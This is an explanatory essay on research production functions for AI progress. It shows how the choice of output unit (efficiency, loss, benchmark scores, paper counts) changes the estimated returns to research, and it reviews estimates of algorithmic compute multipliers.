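# Choosing the output variable for AI research production functions

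## What is a research production function, and what can stand as its output?

A research production function is a formula that calculates research output from the inputs and the existing level of technology. In AI research, the inputs are people, AI systems that do some of their work, and computing power (compute) for experiments. The output is better methods for building AI, which have no agreed unit of measurement. Economists have long used these formulas to study why national productivity grows, and AI forecasters have since adopted them to study how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research.

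### The Jones law of motion

Most of the work on AI uses one formula, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) R^λ

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that reaches that level with half the compute doubles A. R is research effort, with all the inputs combined into one quantity. θ is a constant that sets the overall pace and makes the units consistent.

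A is a stock, something that accumulates, while dA/dt is a flow, the amount that research adds to the stock per year. The left side of the equation divides the flow by the stock, which gives a growth rate. Suppose efficiency rises from 100 to 150 in one year and from 150 to 200 in the next. The flow is 50 in both years, but the growth rate falls from 50% to 33%, so research slowed down if measured by the growth rate but not if measured by the flow.

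The exponent λ measures how the rate of progress scales with the effort applied at one moment. Doubling effort doubles the rate if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes values below 1 to duplication, as when two teams pursue the same idea.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, where an "idea" is a proportional improvement. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given research effort produces by 2^β, so constant effort sustains constant percentage growth only if β is zero. Jones sometimes writes the same law in terms of the absolute change in A, as dA/dt = R^λ A^φ, where φ is 1 − β. When β is between 0 and 1, each further per cent is harder to get than the last, but each further absolute unit is easier. His estimate for the density of computer chips, about 0.2, falls in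 this range. For the whole US economy he puts β at about 3, taking λ as 1, so even absolute gains get harder.

The ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, combines the two effects, and it has a convenient property that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive in a couple of lines. If A grows at a steady rate, the left side of the law is constant, so the right side must be constant too. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives, with g for a growth rate:

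0 = λ g_R − β g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

So r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, the growth rates are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 2 = 0.69 (natural logarithms), and r = ln 3 / ln 2 = 1.58. Each doubling of effort has then come with 1.58 doublings of efficiency. In steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so r is also the number of doublings of output per doubling of cumulative effort.

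The two growth rates are not enough to separate λ from β. An r of 1.58 fits λ = 1 with β = 0.63 and λ = 0.5 with β = 0.32 equally well. In the first case, tripling A makes the next percentage gain twice as hard (3^0.63 is 2), the doubling of effort exactly offsets this, and growth stays steady. To fit all the parameters of the law, an analyst needs the value of A on at least four dates, and further data to allow for noise. Erdil and colleagues call dividing the growth rates the "naive method" and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work. It can mislead when growth is not steady and λ is small, but AI data are often so sparse that people use it anyway.

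### Putting labour and compute into one number

Researchers and chips have no natural common unit, so combining them into research effort, R, requires a formula. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, divide the inputs into human labour, compute that runs AI researchers, and experimental compute, which is used for research runs. They take the growth rate of effort as the average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If a lab spends a third of its research budget on staff, whose number doubles each year, and two thirds on compute, which triples, effort grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year. The weights are right only if the lab minimises its costs, since then the last dollar spent on each input buys the same amount of effort. The formula also assumes that every input interacts with the existing stock of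 technology in the same way, so that history with human researchers is a guide to a future with artificial ones. The public data are poor, and Cunningham and colleagues found none on what labs spend to run AI researchers.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. In AI research, it is the percentage by which a lab increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If the lab uses 0.5% more compute per researcher, σ is 0.5. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, and at very high σ they are almost interchangeable. When σ is below 1, increasing one input alone can raise output only up to a limit set by the other, so adding more AI researchers to a fixed cluster for experiments would eventually contribute almost nothing. This limit disappears when σ is 1 or above. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl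 Wu tried in 2025 to estimate σ for AI research from changes in relative prices, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, describe the result as inconclusive.

### From national productivity to AI software

In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so a country with twice as many researchers should grow twice as fast. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction, because the number of researchers had risen a great deal while productivity growth had stayed flat or fallen. Jones proposed the law as a modification of Romer's model, in which a positive β reconciles the rise in researchers with the lack of faster growth.

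*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied the argument to individual industries and products, including computer chips, crop yields and medicine. In its best-known case, doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the end of the period studied as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about 35% a year, but if β had been zero, its growth rate would have risen 18-fold along with research effort.

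Choosing the output was difficult even here. According to the revision history in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the team added the semiconductor industry's productivity growth as an alternative to density in the second version of the paper, in March 2018. They also dropped some outputs that looked excellent, because an output measure is useful in a production function only if someone can identify the effort that produced it. The falling price of light, for example, is a long and clean series, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and the team could not work out whose research to count as the input.

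Erdil and colleagues then applied the law to software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. Because A needs to be an efficiency, they used a curve relating Elo to computing time to convert each gain into the extra computing time that would have given the same strength. They measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. The study of AI models follows the same pattern, with much worse data on both output and effort.

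### Patents or productivity

Economists disagreed about which output to use well before anyone applied research production functions to AI. The two usual choices, patents (a count of ideas) and total factor productivity (the part of economic output that labour and capital do not account for), can lead to opposite conclusions.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to the records of all private-sector employers in the United States from 1977 to 2021. They reproduce the familiar finding that research inputs tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Within firms, 1% more research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start and 0.48% more at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker did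 not weaken. Fort and colleagues conclude that other forces have held growth down, and that earlier studies could attribute slow growth to ideas getting harder to find only by assuming that growth in ideas turns one-for-one into growth in output.

How much of a contradiction this is depends on what one patent adds. With λ at 1, the law implies that the flow of improvements per unit of effort is θ A^(1−β), which rises as technology advances whenever β is below 1. If each patent adds a fixed amount to the stock, patents per dollar can rise while proportional improvements get harder to find, and both camps can be right. But in some growth models, each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage. The yearly number of patents would then be proportional to the growth rate, and a rise in patents per dollar would be evidence against a positive β. We cannot tell from patent records alone which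 reading is correct. Patents also cover only some ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and a change in patent law can change the count without any change in research.

Productivity has a different weakness, which is that nobody observes it. Statisticians take the growth of output, subtract what the growth of labour and capital can explain, and call the remainder productivity. Every choice they make, such as how to value education or what share of income to credit to workers, affects the remainder. Erdil and colleagues cite China after 1978, where one set of estimates has productivity growing by 3.6% a year and another, using a different GDP series, has it growing by roughly zero. Dividing both by the same growth in research effort gives a sizeable r for the first estimate and an r of about zero for the second.

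Algorithmic efficiency is also a residual. Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute, and efficiency is the improvement that the extra compute does not explain. An analyst can measure how the compute needed to reach a fixed score on one benchmark falls over time, or can fit a statistical model to many systems and estimate an average. Erdil and colleagues find neither method fully satisfactory, because a single number cannot describe software progress. A new method may save far more compute in a large training run than in a small one, and help more on a narrow test than on a broad one.

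### Four candidates for AI

The compute multiplier is the measure closest to A in the Jones law. It is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for the same performance. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6 times a year.

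The same progress can also be measured as the change in performance at fixed compute. One measure of performance is loss, a model's average error in predicting unseen text, so lower is better. If an old recipe and a new one use equal compute and reach losses of, say, 3.0 and 2.9, the output of the research that led from one to the other is 0.1. This is close to what a researcher sees when an experiment finishes.

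Research output can be measured by benchmark gains, which show improvement in what models can do. One such measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The output would be the increase in this horizon, such as a rise from one hour to two. Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, puts many benchmarks on one scale and gives each model a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use this index for their own calculation but note that both measures have flaws.

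The simplest output measure is a count of papers, patents, or innovations that developers have adopted. If labs adopted ten new training techniques last year and fifteen this year, output rose by half by this measure. A count doesn't require a model of how performance depends on compute, but it gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new architecture unless someone corrects for quality. Fort and colleagues do this for patents by also counting citations and breakthrough patents. It is also not always clear whether a count should represent research output or research effort, since economists have used patents for both.

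### Why r = 1 gets so much attention

The choice between these measures matters because so much depends on one number, r. Epoch AI, the research organisation that tracks trends in AI and where Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho wrote their survey, sets out the usual argument in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute, research effort is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next proportional improvement come faster, and progress accelerates by itself, while if r is below 1, progress slows. Forecasters have therefore used r > 1 as the test of whether automated AI research would take off without more chips or more people.

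For the whole US economy, r is estimated at about 0.32, well below the threshold. For the chess engine, Epoch AI reports 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, close enough to the threshold that a different measure of output could plausibly put r above it.

The argument also works only if A is the amount of research work that AI systems produce when run on a given quantity of computation, because only then does doubling A double the effort. Several of the software series that Epoch AI analyses measure something else. The computer vision series tracks the compute needed for training, and the series for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, tracks how much experience the system needs. Epoch AI draws the line at r = 1 on its chart for these fields too, but warns that crossing it does not always mean much.

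## How does changing the unit of output change the fitted parameters?

Two analysts can agree on every fact about a field's progress and still report different returns to research (r) because they measure progress in different units. The same history may give an r of 1.2 in one unit and 0.6 in another. The difference is easy to calculate when one unit is a power of the other.

### Raising the output to a power

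Suppose efficiency A follows the Jones law, but an analyst records B = A^c, where c is a positive constant. With c = 0.5, for example, B is the square root of A. The growth rate of B is c times the growth rate of A:

(dB/dt)/B = c (dA/dt)/A = c θ A^(−β) R^λ

The right side still contains A. Since A = B^(1/c), the term A^(−β) equals B^(−β/c), which gives:

(dB/dt)/B = (cθ) B^(−β/c) R^λ

This is the Jones law again with different constants. λ is the same as before, β has become β/c, and the returns to research have become λ/(β/c) = c·r. (This derivation is original, as are the worked examples below. None comes from a published source.)

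Multiplying A by a constant has a smaller effect than raising it to a power, because it changes only θ. Erdil and colleagues rely on this when they set efficiency and effort to 1 at the start of several software series, a step they call "nothing more than a change of units". *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), which models new knowledge as the product of computing resources and labour, has a productivity term that absorbs the scale of measurement in the same way. Neither term can absorb the effect of raising output to a power, because each is a constant.

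Suppose efficiency and research effort both double every year, so that r = 1, with λ = 1 and β = 1. The square root of efficiency grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, so it takes two years to double. Effort doubles twice in that time, so r = 0.5 when the square root is used as the output.

Now suppose the analyst measures output using reducible loss, the part of a model's loss above the floor that no model can beat, and that this loss falls as A^(−0.05) at fixed physical compute. The analyst takes the inverse, A^0.05, so that output rises with research progress. This output grows by 3.5% a year and takes 20 years to double, while effort grows about a millionfold. The returns to research are now 0.05.

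| Recorded output | Growth factor per year | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Square root of A | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Inverse of reducible loss, A^0.05 | 1.035 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| ln A, with A = 1 in year 0 | 2.00 from year 1 to 2, 1.10 from year 10 to 11 | 1 | no constant value | 1, falling to 0.14 |

For any future path of effort, the fitted laws in the first three rows predict the same efficiency once the analyst converts their outputs back to A.

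The threshold for r does change, however. The threshold of 1 assumes that effort grows in proportion to A. Effort therefore grows as B^(1/c), and the threshold for B is c. For the inverse of loss, it is 0.05. An analyst who fits r = 0.05 and compares it with 1 would conclude that the field is far from self-accelerating progress, when it is exactly at the threshold.

Whether ideas are "getting harder to find" also depends partly on the unit. Bloom and colleagues use the phrase to refer to proportional gains, and for those the answer is the same for every positive power of A, because switching from A to A^c divides β by c, which doesn't change its sign when c is positive.

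Changing the unit of output can change whether constant research effort adds more or less output each year, because that depends on whether β is above or below 1. Erdil and colleagues fit a β of 0.476 for Stockfish, so constant effort would add more units of efficiency each year. If they had recorded the cube root of efficiency instead, β would have been 1.43, and constant effort would add less to that measure each year.

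### Taking the logarithm

Researchers often plot progress on a logarithmic scale, and some measures, such as chess ratings, behave like logarithms already. If the recorded output is Y = ln A, then the yearly change in Y is the growth rate of A:

dY/dt = θ e^(−βY) R^λ

In the Jones law, the yearly change in output depends on a power of the output. Here it depends on an exponential, so each further unit of Y is harder than the last by a constant factor. To keep Y rising at the same pace, effort has to grow by a factor of e^(β/λ) per unit of Y, or 2.72 in the worked example. The Jones form can't describe this with a constant exponent. Fitting it to the data would give an exponent of 1 + β ln A, which rises without limit as A grows.

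If the analyst measures output as the logarithm of efficiency, the estimated returns to research (r) depend on which years the analyst uses. Base 2 is the simplest choice because the logarithm then counts doublings of efficiency. In the worked example, this count starts at 0 and rises by one each year. Between years 1 and 2, the count doubles while effort doubles, so r = 1. Between years 10 and 11, effort doubles again but the count rises by only 10%, so r = 0.14.

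When output is measured in doublings of efficiency, the fitted parameters also depend on where the count starts. Suppose the analyst compares every model with an older one that is 1,024 times less efficient than the model of year 0. This multiplies every value of A by 1,024, which doesn't change r if A is the output. But the count of doublings now starts at 10, so between years 1 and 2 it rises from 11 to 12 instead of from 1 to 2, and r is 0.13 instead of 1.

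The Epoch Capabilities Index also has an arbitrary zero, and Cunningham and colleagues take the exponential of the index before they calculate elasticities. Shifting the zero point then only multiplies the output by a constant.

### A rule for choosing between X, log X and exp(X)

When it is unclear whether X, log X or exp(X) should stand for A, Erdil and colleagues propose choosing the one for which exponentially growing inputs eventually give exponentially growing output. The Jones law has this property in the long run, so a series without it will fit the law badly.

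In the worked example, the rule excludes ln A, which rises by the same amount every year while effort doubles, and exp(A), which grows faster than exponentially. The rule also explains why Erdil and colleagues convert Stockfish's Elo gains into efficiency factors. Elo behaves like a logarithm of efficiency, so they treat a gain of E points as multiplying efficiency by exp(E/142.987), which doubles it every 99 points.

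But the square root of A also passes the test, and so does A^0.05. If A grows exponentially, so does every positive power of A, so an analyst could follow the rule and arrive at any positive r. For Stockfish, the curve that relates Elo to computing time determines the power, not the rule. Changing the constant 142.987 raises efficiency to a power, so r is inversely proportional to the constant. If the constant were 118, which means 82 points per doubling of computing time instead of 99, the estimate would rise from 0.825 to 1, an increase only slightly larger than its standard error.

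The word "eventually" causes a second difficulty. Erdil and colleagues solve the Jones law exactly and find that A^β rises in proportion to accumulated effort, with each moment's effort raised to the power λ. In the worked example, with β and λ both 1, research adds 1 unit of efficiency in the first year, 2 in the second, 4 in the third and so on. If the field had started with an efficiency of 10 instead of 1, the series would run 10, 11, 13, 17, 25. Dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's over the first three years gives an r of about 0.26, although the true value is 1 and efficiency will eventually almost double each year. A short record can't show whether a series has the long-run behaviour that the rule refers to, so the analyst has to assume it.

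Even with a long record, passing the test would show only that the law fits. Suppose a benchmark's scores rise by five points and research effort doubles each year. The exponential of the score satisfies the law whether the benchmark tests AI research or trivia. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether doubling that quantity helps later research at all.

### When analysts infer the output through a model

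In the cases so far, the analysts knew A and differed only in how they expressed it. But A is often a latent variable that analysts must infer through a model, as they do with productivity. Erdil and colleagues describe an analyst who can measure the effort and knows that the law holds for some A, but does not know how to construct that A. The choice of model then affects r, as with the Chinese productivity estimates.

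One example is a growth model that Jones published in 2022, which includes a term for the misallocation of resources. If part of the rise in measured productivity came from moving people and capital to better uses, ideas account for less of it. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research inputs grew by 5.15%, and dividing productivity growth by input growth gives an r of 0.27. If better allocation accounted for a third of the productivity growth, r would be 0.18.

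Their figure for SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true, depends even more on inference because they had no direct efficiency series for the field. They took another team's finding that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware, and concluded that efficiency had doubled every two years. Dividing growth rates then gives an r of 4.17, the highest of the four fields they treated this way. Progress on some SAT problems has been much slower. If efficiency on a class of problems doubled every four years, the same calculation would give an r of 2.1.

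Some errors in the model act like a change of unit. If the model wrongly attributes a constant fifth of efficiency growth to compute, the analyst is effectively recording A^0.8. The fitted λ is then correct, and the fitted r is 20% too low, which dividing by 0.8 corrects. But if the model subtracts a fixed 0.2 from the growth rate every year, regardless of how fast efficiency is growing, the recorded series no longer follows a Jones law, and the fitted λ can be wrong too. The analyst can't tell these two errors apart as long as growth is steady.

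Economists who study child development have the same problem. Their production functions model a child's later skills as a function of present skills and parents' investment, but they observe only test scores, and skill has no natural scale. Freyberger (2021), in *Normalizations and misspecification in skill formation models*, shows that without further assumptions, researchers cannot tell from such data whether they are seeing "all kids getting smarter or tests becoming easier."

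The usual remedy is to fix the scale by assumption. Freyberger gives a formal test of when this is harmless. Fixing the scale is a true normalisation with respect to a quantity if the same values of that quantity fit the data with or without the restriction. The same restriction can pass this test for one quantity and fail it for another. In one common class of skill models, changing the scale changes the coefficients but not predictions about rank, such as a prediction that a certain investment would move a child from the 10th percentile to the 30th.

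In the Jones law, setting efficiency to 1 in the first year does not change λ, β or r. Treating the recorded series as A rather than a power of A does not change λ or forecasts of the series itself, but it does change β and r.

Freyberger warns about skill models that use a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, a standard formula for combining inputs. The formula already determines the scale of skill, so fixing the scale again adds a restriction that may be false. Recording a measure in months instead of years can then change the estimated effect of parents' investment.

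The choice of power is similarly restricted when efficiency appears inside research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) calculate the number of AI researchers as A times the compute available to run them, divided by the compute each one needs, and add this to the number of human researchers. Using the square root of A instead would give the wrong number of AI researchers, so the power of A can't be chosen freely in this model.

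### What survives a change of unit

Relabelling the output never changes the elasticity of substitution, σ, because σ depends only on which mixes of inputs produce equal output. The combinations of researchers and compute that produce a given amount of research form a curve, and σ describes how sharply that curve bends. The curve bends in the same way whether the analyst calls that amount 1 or 100, or takes its square root.

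Whitfill and Wu can therefore estimate σ without measuring research output. They assume that each lab chooses the cheapest mix of compute and researchers for whatever amount of research effort it wants. Under this assumption, the logarithm of compute per researcher rises by σ for each unit rise in the logarithm of wages relative to compute prices, regardless of the amount of effort. Their estimate still depends heavily on how they define the inputs, falling from 2.58 to −0.10 when they measure compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support.

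Switching to a different kind of output can change σ because it changes the curves of equal output. Ten researchers with 1,000 chips and twenty researchers with 500 chips might write the same number of papers, while the first group finds a larger compute multiplier for a frontier model. Relabelling the paper count can't reproduce that difference, because both groups would still get the same value.

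Replacing A with a positive power of A also leaves the sign of β unchanged, so one result about bottlenecks does not depend on the unit. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, AI researchers can set off explosive growth in A only if β is negative. They find a negative β implausible because constant human effort would then be enough for an explosion too. If σ is above 1, the condition is that λ exceeds β, and an analyst can reverse that comparison by recording a different power of A without adjusting the threshold.

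λ survives a rescaling of the stock, as the first derivation showed, but not a rescaling of the flow. If an analyst records the square root of the growth rate and leaves A alone, λ and β both halve and r stays the same. A true λ of 1 would then appear as 0.5, which looks like duplicated work even if there was none. This is a risk with counts of papers or patents, which are flows. Fort and colleagues' elasticity of 0.48 between research spending and patents, for example, works as a λ for patents. It is also the λ for technology only if yearly improvement is proportional to the number of patents.

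λ depends on the unit of effort as well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling every input doubles research effort, and point out that this costs them nothing, because effort is itself a latent index and its elasticity absorbs any other returns to scale. An analyst who recorded the square of their index would find half the λ and half the r.

λ is also hard to estimate. In the US productivity data, research inputs and productivity rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, for separating λ from β, the 67 years of data contain only about three years' worth of information. Their estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. Their estimate of r is about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056, once they exclude fits in which more research slows progress. So they can estimate r well, but r depends on the unit of output and λ does not.

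With very little data, even the conversion from r to c·r can fail. For each of four software fields, including computer vision, Erdil and colleagues had only one overall growth figure, which they combined with a prior (a starting distribution for the parameters) whose median r is 1. An analyst who measured output as the square root of efficiency would need to halve that median to 0.5 to be consistent. If the analyst kept the same prior instead, the resulting estimate might not be exactly half of theirs.

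Changing the unit of output can change separate elasticities but leave their ratio the same. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the level of AI technology as a hidden quantity with no natural units. Efficiency, the research work that AI systems do per unit of compute, rises with this level with an elasticity η. Raising the hidden level to a power c divides both η and β by c, so λη/β stays the same. In steady growth, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it can be estimated without choosing a unit for the hidden level. The unit of a capability score cancels from the feedback gain in the same way. But the ratio still depends on the unit of efficiency. An analyst who recorded the square root of research work per unit of compute would get half of Tadepalli's value.

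## How are compute multipliers estimated, and do they hold at every scale?

Analysts who choose algorithmic efficiency as the output usually estimate it by fitting a curve to models that different groups trained in different years, because labs rarely publish side-by-side tests of an old design and a new one at full size. This gives a compute multiplier for each year of progress, such as 3×. A single multiplier is enough only if better methods save the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size, but experiments suggest that the proportion saved by some of the most important methods changes with the size of the run.

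### A scaling law with a date in it

The standard method starts from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

L is the model's loss. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. L₀ is the loss that no model can go below, and a, b, p and q are constants. The middle term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the last term is the extra loss from limited text.

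Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the date of publication:

L = L₀ + (a/N^p) e^(−u(Y−Y₀)) + (b/D^q) e^(−v(Y−Y₀))

Y is the date in years and Y₀ is a reference year. Including the date allows a newer model to have a lower loss than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of text. The constants u and v are the yearly rates at which the size and text terms shrink when N and D are fixed. Each year, the size term is divided by e^u, which has the same effect on loss as multiplying N by e^(u/p). The change in the text term can be converted into an equivalent gain in D in the same way. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so multiplying the two gains gives the compute multiplier.

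Suppose, for illustration, that p and q are both 0.1, the size term shrinks at a rate of 4% a year, and the text term shrinks at 6%. A year of progress is then worth e^0.4 = 1.49 times as many parameters and e^0.6 = 1.82 times as much text, or 2.72 times as much compute. The compute needed for a fixed loss halves every 8.3 months. These results depend heavily on the exponents. If p and q were 0.05, the same yearly reductions in the two terms would be worth 7.4 times as much compute, rather than 2.72.

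Ho and colleagues fitted versions of this formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their loss on three standard collections of text. They compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well a fit to the rest predicted its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a fixed loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a multiplier of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later stages that turn it into an assistant or a reasoner.

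Their estimates, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, imply a total efficiency gain of about 22,000×. The physical compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold over the same years.

### Weak points in the historical estimate

People often quote this result as "3× a year", which makes it sound more certain than it is. The conference version of Ho and colleagues' paper gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months for the doubling time, or 64× to 1.5× a year.

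Much of the uncertainty comes from newer models usually being bigger too. The fit has to divide the fall in loss between scale and date, but the data contain few large old models or small new ones to help separate the two effects. If the fit attributes too much of the improvement to scale, p and q come out too high and u and v too low. Both errors lower the ratios u/p and v/q, on which the multiplier depends.

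Parker Whitfill has pointed to a related bias. The formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods on any given date. If the labs with the best methods also train the biggest models, the fit attributes some of the benefit of their methods to scale and understates progress. If groups with little compute publish only their unusually efficient models, the fit overstates progress. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, discusses the objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho calls it potentially devastating and accepts that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate.

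The form of the equation is also uncertain. If p and q are constant over time, each new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions with different kinds of exponents, including ones that change over time, and these predicted the left-out models almost as well. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether new methods shift the whole curve by a constant factor or make it steeper.

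The team also did not find a gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, between any two models in their data. This is unsurprising, since nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a modern amount of compute. The total is therefore an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues warn against concluding that today's methods could match a large older model with a tiny training run. Some recent methods may do little at small scale, and some old ones may have stopped helping as models grew.

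### What later estimates hold fixed

Anson Ho's own best guess for the rate of progress has since risen to about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, as given in the same post for Epoch AI. This guess holds general capability fixed and counts all training compute, including post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after it has learned to predict text. It is a judgement based on a scattered literature rather than a single fit. One team got 6× a year from its main method and 20× from a simpler regression, and the uncertainty ranges of the pre-training estimates together run from about 1.1× to 300×. Ho also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute. Comparing such models implies 2× to 5× a year.

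In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured how the cost of running models that reach a given benchmark score changed over time. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (word fragments) it processed during the test by the lowest available price per token. They related this cost to the score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

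Prices also fall because chips get cheaper and companies cut their margins. To remove these effects, the team looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They also divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a decline of about 3× a year that they attribute to better algorithms. The rate varied widely with the score they held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost fell by 31× a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7× for the lowest, before any correction for hardware.

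*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the price estimate with the 2024 study and with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Their halving times are close, at 7½, 8 and 6 months respectively. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the price study measures the price of using a model while the 2024 study measures the compute needed to train one. Developers can lower one by raising the other, for example by training a small model on far more text than is optimal for its training budget. The model is then cheaper to run at a given score but takes more compute to train, which would appear as progress in the price study and as a step backwards in the 2024 study.

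### Catching up with an existing model

The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly other developers can match an existing capability. This method doesn't require a scaling law. The analyst picks a score, finds the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fits a line to those records.

Epoch AI lists one such analysis of models from 2023 to 2025. It used an index that averages ten benchmarks and fitted a line at each of a dozen score levels. The lines give a median of 16× a year and a weighted average of about 60×. The 60× figure attracted the most attention.

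| Estimate | Held fixed | What falls | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss on standard texts | Pre-training compute | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | General capability | All training compute | About 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2024–2025 | Score on one benchmark | Cost of running an open model, after hardware gains | About 3 |
| Catch-up analysis, 2023–2025 | Score on a ten-benchmark index | Lowest training compute of any model at that score | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) |

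Rerunning the analysis without Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 left the median at 16× and lowered the weighted average only from 60× to 44×. Critics had objected that a few compute-heavy models drove the 60× figure. These two had a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, and when such a model is the first to reach a score, almost any later model that matches it will look like a breakthrough. The critic who had named the two models withdrew the claim that they were the main cause.

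The lines are still very noisy, with slopes ranging from 2× to about 30,000× a year. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over a year, that fivefold monthly gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million×, which is implausible.

Even a precise catch-up rate would not be the growth rate of A at the frontier, because followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one, BERT, and kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to produce BERT. A lab at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it could not use this technique to reach a new level of capability with the compute it already has.

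Followers can also train with less compute by using more when the model runs. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B overtook the older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40× a year. But it costs more to use because it reasons at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores rose only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test fixed.

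### Testing methods one at a time

Observational estimates give a total without showing which methods produced it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000× by experiment. They built a small language model (3.6 million parameters) with the Transformer design, which nearly all current language models use. They then ran ablations, replacing one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

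Most of the gains were small. A newer way of encoding word order reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Switching from plain gradient descent to Adam, now the usual method for adjusting parameters during training, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it reduced it by a factor of 1.87. The choice of schedule for changing the learning rate made less than a 5% difference.

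When the team combined the changes, the total saving was smaller than the product of the separate savings. They built a "retro" Transformer with four older components and measured a saving of 1.33×, compared with a predicted 3.55×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before the Transformer arrived in 2017. The measured saving was 7.9×, compared with a predicted 21.7×.

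Gundlach and colleagues suggest that components work best with others from the same period. Putting a Model T engine into a modern car might make it worse than the original Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributed. But the size of the shortfall depends on how they measure it. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted across several model sizes, while individual training runs give 2.7× and 5.9×. The gains from the four Transformer components may therefore come fairly close to multiplying, while those along the whole path from the LSTM do not.

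An output series built by adding up published gains can overstate progress. On a logarithmic scale, the separate measurements overstate progress from the LSTM by about half (ln 21.7 is 3.08, compared with 2.07 for ln 7.9).

The total at this small scale is only about 76×, even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A factor of 290 remains unexplained.

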